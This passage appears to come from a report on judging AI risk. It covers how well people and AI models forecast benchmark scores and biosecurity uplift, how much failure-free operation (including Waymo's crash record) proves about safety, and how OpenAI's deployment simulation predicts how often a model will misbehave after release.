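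The largest error was on Cybench, which Murray and colleagues had used in their pilot. Some forecasters had assumed that developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. OSWorld's designers changed most of its tasks in July, so the forecast and the result don't refer to quite the same test.

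Many participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Over these five questions and two others, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained it. This is far better than the business students did in the laboratory, but it is weak evidence of calibration because the 906 ranges concern only seven outcomes.

A simple formula did about as well as the median forecaster on the two tests where they can be compared. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) extrapolated past progress by fitting a straight line between models' release dates and their ratings in a public contest where users choose the better of two answers, then an S-shaped curve between those ratings and test scores. The formula predicted scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for January 2026, slightly closer to the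 actual results than the median forecast on both tests.

These figures assumed that engineers would work hard to get the best out of each model. With only basic supporting software, the formula predicted 54% and 55%. Forecasters therefore have to specify how much effort the testers will make, or their forecast for SWE-bench Verified could be off by 33 percentage points.

AI progress in 2026 again exceeded most forecasts. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The score reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI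 published a computer-checked solution to one of these, found by AI agents. A few months earlier, top human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening during the year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and striking misses are more likely to attract attention. But people made these forecasts in surveys and panels before the results came in, and most of the errors Todd found were in the same direction. A developer who uses such forecasts to decide when safeguards must be ready should plan for AI to reach the threshold earlier than forecast.

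### Predicting a company's own rating

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it gave its models. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated four areas of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, and 65% to the same rise for model autonomy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three rises happened. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. The average Brier score for the other three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

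The 30% was the forecast probability that OpenAI would decide to give a high rating, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters underestimated how dangerous the models would become. A high rating meant that a model could help an expert create a novel threat, or help someone with basic training create a known kind of threat. To predict the rating, forecasters had to judge what the models would be able to do, how OpenAI would test them, how much doubt it would accept, and whether it would be reluctant to report a high risk. Epoch AI thinks that forecasters mainly underestimated how much the models would help non-experts.

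A company can also raise a rating as a precaution, just as several developers added precautionary safeguards in 2025. A forecast of such a rating helps people plan for the safeguards that come with it. As evidence about the danger itself, the forecast is only as good as the company's tests and rules. A company that forecasts its own ratings also has some control over whether the forecasts come true.

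### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that measured practical help from AI more directly. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety filters.

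The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with a full laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training. Their tasks followed the general steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

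Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists). The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without it. Superforecasters came closest to the results, at 16% and 8%, while virologists expected 40% and 30%. The differences between these groups could be due to chance, but virologists may well have forgotten how hard their routine work is for a beginner.

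Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but they may have been right that AI would roughly double the number. Four of 77 people in the trial succeeded, so the underlying success rate is probably between about 1% and 13%, well below the forecast of 27%. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it, and this range includes the ratio of about 2.3 implied by the median forecasts.

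Other measures from the trial suggest a smaller benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could be below 1.

### High scores and practical help

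AI helped novices much more on computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virus experiments, their average score rose from 5% to 28%.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The models in the Active Site trial gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

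This gap makes it hard to turn test results into estimates of harm. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters in 2025 how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025.

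If the experts' estimates were right, the risk for 2028 should then have been 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked their own panel about a similar outbreak in the same year, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The panels had different members, so this doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But it would be unwise to treat the fivefold increase as a measured effect of passing the test. People may give a high conditional estimate partly because they imagine that a world in which AI passes the test is distant and very different.

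The experts' estimates for safeguards have the same weakness. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These estimates are a reason to investigate both measures, but nobody has observed the predicted rise or fall in risk.

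Forecasters have often underestimated test scores, and in the Active Site trial they overestimated practical help, but this pattern has exceptions. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025 and badly underestimated a practical outcome, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. The evidence on practical help comes mainly from one trial of models now well over a year old. After learning its results, the panel expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. That forecast could be too low if, for example, the new models are better at finding mistakes in photographs of an experiment.

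### From short-run accuracy to distant risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to learn whose views on distant risks deserve trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the people who did best on short-run questions did not agree about the risks up to 2100, and that correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-run risks were all close to zero. Agreement among the most accurate forecasters would have been a reason to give their estimates more weight.

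Superforecasters and experts had almost the same overall accuracy, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. However well the no-change rule scores in ordinary years, it can never predict a first catastrophe. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

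The participants underestimated progress in AI, but they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Raising all their technology forecasts to correct for the misses on AI would have made the carbon capture forecasts worse.

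Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run risks despite the lack of correlation. With only 38 resolved questions, luck probably accounts for much of the difference between people's scores, which would hide a modest link. The questions that resolve in 2030 will give a better measure. Even a strong link would only show that accurate short-run forecasters tend to agree about distant risks, and they could all be wrong. For now, the tournament provides no basis for choosing between superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk and experts' higher ones, and months of debate between the two groups did not settle the disagreement.

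Estimates of nearer risks also vary widely. In Parry and colleagues' panel, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial, it still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Suppose such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. The safeguard would save an average of $1.5 billion a year at the median estimate of 0.3% but only $25 million at 0.005%, so it would be worth buying only at the higher estimate.

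The panel responded to evidence. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed. But they had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may have moved towards the group.

### Forecasts by AI models

AI models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so a developer could consult them far more often than a human panel. They have also improved quickly at forecasting. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters led a team of bots by 20 points on the forecasting platform Metaculus, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted one commentator's guess that AI would match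 top human forecasters in ten to 15 years with another's guess of one to two years. By July 2026 the institute had concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI had probably matched them on the institute's own benchmark.

That benchmark, ForecastBench, avoids the worst flaw in earlier tests by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet. As Epoch AI explains, some come from prediction markets and others from databases of economic, political and other statistics. Many researchers had tested models on past events while trying to keep later information from them, but Paleka and colleagues show how answers leak through anyway. Suppose a researcher in 2025 takes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question had an answer by 2025 can deduce that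 it was no. At least 10% of the questions in one dataset were trivial for similar reasons. Search engines also return pages with the wrong dates, or rank old pages using later knowledge.

A model can still do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying people, because the benchmark gives forecasters the prediction market's price, which combines many human forecasts. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined results for 527 forecasters in August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median came close but didn't clearly beat the price either. Two forecasters who repeated the price would tie, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence about either one's own skill.

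Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the original project and sells superforecasters' services, also disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, using statistics to adjust for the difference. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are disproportionately those with the shortest horizons. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both points are fair, and they make it uncertain exactly when AI caught up. AI has still come close, since AI forecasters now also match or beat top humans in Metaculus's main contest.

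Safety decisions usually depend on conditional questions. The electricity supplier's manager, for example, wants to know how much the chance of a leak would fall if the model could no longer open accounts. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI models in about 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers thought in 2026 that models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

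Even a perfect conditional forecast might not tell the manager whether restricting a model reduces leaks. Companies that restrict their models may be the ones that had reason to fear an attack, so leaks could be more common among them even if the restriction works. Researchers at the institute are testing models on a strategy game to isolate the effect of a decision. They can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to see what difference the change makes, which nobody can do with the launch of a real system.

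### A dashboard of catastrophic risk

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method. Four leading models, at first GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, each estimate the probability of an event, and the dashboard reports their median. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models search the web themselves and give short reasons, and the forecasts are updated weekly.

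The main question is whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute asked a panel of human experts a similar question in May and June 2026.

| Period | AI models' median | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. This fivefold range may understate the uncertainty, because the models were trained on similar text and can find the same published estimates online, so they may disagree less than independent forecasters would.

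Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on how the term is defined. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged catastrophic outcomes more than 10% likely if society continued on its present course, where a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This figure isn't directly comparable with AIRO's 0.47% because the two estimates cover very different events.

In AIRO, when each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it had forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. This forecast is conditional and concerns both AI and a very rare event, which are the kinds of question on which forecasters have the weakest records. The absolute level of risk could be wrong by a factor of ten without anybody finding out for decades, so the dashboard is better suited to showing changes in the models'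 estimates. A sudden jump would be a good reason to read the sources they cite.

### The dispute over catastrophe probabilities

Some critics think governments should not use estimates of existential risk from AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, but they see no validated method behind the judgements people have offered. They also argue that a government must give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a number does not count as a reason.

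Tetlock partly answers the claim that there are no similar events. Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, or with countries leaving other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the reference classes proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, don't help predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Reference classes can probably help with parts of the problem, such as estimating how often safety equipment fails in an emergency, but not with all of it.

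Another reply is that superforecasters' skill may be general. Kokotajlo points out that geopolitical questions are varied, and that people who were accurate on some tended to be accurate on others. But this evidence covers only questions that resolve within a few years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk poorly, because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

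The strongest argument for keeping the numbers is that decisions imply them anyway. A government that ignores a risk is acting as if the risk were small, as the electricity supplier's manager would be by approving the launch. Written estimates let people see where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. For example, the panel for the laboratory trial said that the outbreak risk would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. Even if 0.7% is wrong, a developer can learn from the estimate that the result of such a trial ought to affect its safeguards.

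Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. They limit their objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. But releasing a powerful model is hard to treat as a private decision. If a developer releases one because its forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, the people exposed to that risk have as much reason to ask where the number came from as they would if a government had used it.

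## What failure-free operation proves about a system

Besides forecasts, the electricity supplier's manager has a short operating record from the pilot. In 20,000 conversations, no customer saw another's data. If a system gets through n independent uses without a failure, engineers conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For the pilot, 3/n is 15 exposures per 100,000 conversations. At a million conversations a month, the full launch could therefore expose data 150 times a month and still be consistent with the pilot's record.

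### Where the 3 comes from

If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A different confidence level changes only the 3, which becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%.

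The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. It doesn't mean that a system with a clean run has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that also depends on what share of the systems tested are bad. Suppose 100 systems take the test. Ten almost never fail, and 90 have failure rates just above 3/n. All ten good systems will pass, along with four or five of the bad ones, so about 30% of the systems that pass will be bad.

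### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, the death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

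Showing that a car is safe takes far less driving when the harm is more common. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches them. But real cars do have accidents, so their accident rate has to be estimated, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and even longer if the car were safer.

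Aviation sets a much stricter target of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, proving this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that nobody could establish such a claim for software before an aircraft entered service. As Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini summarise it in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), engineers couldn't convincingly show that the software had no faults, and couldn't feasibly test it enough to show that any remaining faults were harmless. Western aviation regulators look instead at how developers built and checked the software.

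The supplier could show a more modest claim, such as that its model exposes data less than once in 100,000 conversations. This would take 300,000 conversations without an exposure, or about nine days of full use, but real customers would bear the risk during that time.

### Adding what engineers already know

The 3/n rule ignores everything known about a system before its first use. In an invented example from a workshop talk by Strigini (2025), 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one in 100 chance. A passenger who knows only that a model is new and certified faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. Real assessments made before operation can also be badly wrong, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing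 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

Failure-free operation reduces the doubt. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the passenger's risk is about one in 7 million by Bayes' theorem, because a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then. But this depends on how often bad models crash. If they crash once in 1,000 flights instead of once in 100, they have a 37% chance of surviving the first 1,000, and the risk afterwards is still about one in 25,000.

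Nobody knows that detail in practice. An ordinary Bayesian calculation nevertheless requires a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, so analysts often pick a mathematically convenient curve. With no failures in the data, or only one, the shape of the curve can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this in three steps:

1. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal.
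2. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the assessor finds the one that gives the safety claim the least support, given what happened in operation.
3. The assessor updates that prior with the operating record and reports the result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question. In their example, the car is designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that it meets this goal. The assessor needs to prove only that the car is as safe as human drivers.

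If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior has just two possibilities. With 90% probability the car only just meets its goal, and with 10% probability it is very slightly worse than a human. A slightly worse car is the hardest kind to catch, because it has the best chance of a clean run among all the cars that fail the claim. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are

(0.9 / 0.1) × exp(n × (h − g)),

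where h is the human death rate per mile and g is the goal. A 95% probability means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistics | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| Conservative, 50% prior confidence | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
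| Conservative, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

Zhao and colleagues report the 69 million and 476 million figures, and the other conservative figures follow from their formula. Only strong prior evidence shortens the test much. If the assessor starts out 50% confident in the claim, the test is almost as long as it would be without prior evidence, and at 10% the assessor needs more miles than RAND calculated. At 95%, the car would need no road test, because the assessor would already be confident enough in the claim.

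The method is therefore only as good as the reasons for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to have no dangerous faults. Like any base rate, this share depends on which systems are counted as similar. Confidence is easier to defend if a simple, separate safety system can stop the car whatever its main software does. For the electricity supplier, an access control that makes other customers' records unreachable would serve the same purpose.

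A single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion, a much larger increase than under classical statistics. This is because Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death per million billion miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the worst prior is one in which a good car is that safe. A death in the first billion miles would be extremely unlikely for such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car is bad. If the assessor could defend a limit of one death per 100 billion miles, about 710 million miles would be enough. Assessors who use the method should report how much their answer depends on this limit.

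Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst prior for a different question. The slightly bad car is the worst case for judging whether the car matches human drivers, but a considerably worse car may raise the expected number of deaths more. An estimate of deaths based on the first prior would then be too optimistic.

### How much detail the log needs

The type of failure also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when there is danger. As long as neither failure has occurred, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes between them.

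After one failure, a limited amount of further failure-free use restores the assessor's 95% confidence if the log records only that the monitor failed. If the log also records the type of failure, the assessor may need up to about 1,000 times as much failure-free use, and under weaker prior beliefs no amount is enough. An assessor with those beliefs can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, in which case one missed danger would prove that this monitor isn't a good one.

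The better log makes the system harder to defend because it includes evidence against the system that the vaguer log left out. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad suggest doing the calculation for every possible mix of types and using the lowest confidence. The infinite requirement comes from an extreme worst case, and an assessor can avoid it by justifying a small minimum rate for each type of failure. The requirement is still a good reason to record types from the start, so that if the supplier's wiring monitor is wrong once, staff know whether it raised a false alarm or missed dangerous advice.

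Sorting failures can be hard. If a car brakes and no accident follows, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these judgements are correct.

### Growing in stages

A developer can also expand a system's use in stages without first proving a failure rate. In what Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping", safe operation on a small scale justifies operation on a somewhat larger scale, which then provides evidence for the next increase. At each stage the developer needs to know only that the next stretch of use will probably pass without an accident.

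The calculation starts with the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, then uses the worst case for everything else, as before. The table shows how many more conversations the supplier could run after its 20,000 clean pilot conversations while keeping at least a 95% chance of no data exposure.

| Prior confidence that no fault exists | Further use, as a multiple of past use | Further conversations |
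|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 | 200,000 |
| 92% | 5 | 100,000 |
| 82% | 1 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 4,000 |
| 7% | 0.04 | 800 |

Failure-free experience adds most to an assessor's confidence when the steps are small. An assessor who is only 50% sure that the model can't expose data can still justify another 4,000 conversations. At that rate of growth, the supplier would need 22 stages to pass a million conversations in total. Larger steps depend mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand. To be 95% confident in going ten times further, the assessor must already have been 93% sure that the model can't expose data.

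A growing service also uses up its margin faster. Suppose past use justifies five times as much further use. A fixed fleet of vehicles that has run for two months can run for another ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the margin lasts only 1.45 times as long as the service has already run, because each month includes more driving than the last. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, doubling production after five years cuts the remaining margin from 7.2 years to 5.8. Managers should therefore recalculate the margin before they expand, even if nothing has failed.

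This version of the method suits a simple vehicle in a mine better than a car on public roads, because a complex system almost certainly has some faults. Over short periods, though, a very low failure rate is close enough to zero. The first accident also destroys all the confidence the method has built up. That is reasonable early on, when an accident would be alarming, but too harsh later, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have one.

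### When the software changes

All these calculations assume the system stays the same. If the supplier's model provider releases a new version, the 20,000 clean conversations are evidence about the old one. Discarding them seems wasteful, but counting them in full assumes the update did no harm.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version of a self-driving car needs, given the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

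The 69 million miles were enough for the old version only because the assessor had 90% confidence in its design. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. That difference explains the last result, which looks absurd because an assessor who ignored the old version might seem better off. If the new design deserves confidence of its own, the assessor should include that in the calculation.

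A trend of steady improvement can't replace evidence from failure-free operation. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models to 528 disengagements in 51 months of Waymo's tests. The models were useful for planning tests, and the best of them estimated that the typical distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. But the latest update could have made the software much worse, and a trend fitted to earlier versions wouldn't show this until failures appeared.

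A failure-free record also counts for less when the system's surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through a city's winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for only as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The record may count for even less after a move to harder conditions.

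### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have a long enough record to estimate some rates directly. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The taxis were in about 183 injury crashes in total, well over the 96 events that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires for an estimate within 20%. Only about three crashes caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

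In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched human crash data to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operates. Waymo's current comparison also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. People don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

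The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's analysis. The results for individual cities agree much less.

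| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference, Waymo's analysis | Difference in police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 4% higher |

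Of the four cities, San Francisco has Waymo's largest advantage over human drivers in one analysis and nearly its smallest in the other. The analyses count different kinds of crash over different periods, and the IIHS sample for Austin was small. But Waymo's crash rate varies little between cities, while the human rate it is compared with varies more than threefold, so the advantage in any one city depends heavily on the human benchmark. The overall result is strong evidence that these taxis injure fewer people than average human drivers would on the same streets. Because that average includes drunk and tired drivers, the result is weaker evidence about how the taxis compare with careful drivers.

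The record doesn't answer RAND's question about deaths. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of 275 million, and the total combines all the software versions the taxis have used. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined. It also warns that classifying crashes from their written descriptions will become impractical as fleets grow.

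A record covers only the conditions in which the system has operated. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the 82% is no evidence about how the cars behave there. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

### What chatbots and agents break

The 3/n rule depends on four assumptions, and a customer-service chatbot or an autonomous software agent can violate all of them.

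| Assumption | How a chatbot or agent breaks it | What happens to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uses are independent | Users copy a trick that works, and an agent's early mistake spoils its later steps | The effective n is smaller than the number of messages or actions |
| The system stays the same | The developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools | Earlier uses count only in part |
| Conditions stay the same | New customers arrive, requests change and attackers adapt | The bound applies only to the old mix of uses |
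| Someone notices every failure | A customer believes a wrong answer and never complains | If staff notice half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n |

The supplier and developer can do the most about the second assumption by keeping each version fixed while they test it and recording which version handled each conversation. Staff can address the fourth by reading a random sample of conversations to estimate how many failures go undetected.

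Independence is harder to ensure. Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several reasons why software failures cluster. One fault can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next failure more likely, or a series of similar inputs can trigger the same fault. If the supplier's 20,000 conversations came from 2,000 customers who each asked the same question ten times, the effective n could be as low as 2,000, which would raise the bound from 15 to 150 exposures per 100,000 conversations.

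Salako and Zhao also find that more failure-free testing can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. A good system would produce a very long run without failures, but so would a bad one whose failures come in rare clusters, if it hasn't reached a cluster yet. An assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system, and some doubt that test results are independent of each other, can't rule out the bad system by running more of the same tests. Varying the customers, the wording and the order of requests would probably help more.

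An agent's record also depends on what counts as one use. An agent that takes 50 steps to change a customer's tariff hasn't passed 50 independent tests, because each step depends on those before it. Counting whole tasks is safer, but tasks that all rely on the same faulty tool may still fail together.

For the large leak that most worries the manager, the relevant n is the number of serious attacks the model has withstood. The pilot customers made none, so their 20,000 conversations put no bound on the risk of such a leak. If hired attackers made 300 varied attempts and all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1% per attempt. At that rate, 1,000 similar attempts by criminals would almost certainly include a success.

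## Predicting how often a model will misbehave after release

When the provider releases a new version of the model the electricity supplier uses, the 20,000 pilot conversations become much less useful as an operating record, but they still show what customers ask. The supplier can replay them, have the new version write fresh replies, and count the false promises of refunds. It can use that count to forecast the new version's production rate, which is how often a behaviour occurs in a model's real use after release.

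OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Researchers add any new kind to their list and freeze the instructions for the AI graders, which label each reply. The share of replies that a grader flags is the predicted rate.
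5. If the company releases the model, the same graders label a sample of real conversations, and researchers compare the two rates.

Because the sample is random, 20 flagged replies in 100,000 is a direct estimate of the rate in real use. The simulation stops after one reply because a real user's next message would depend on what the model said. In early trials, simulating longer exchanges didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

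### Four models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour

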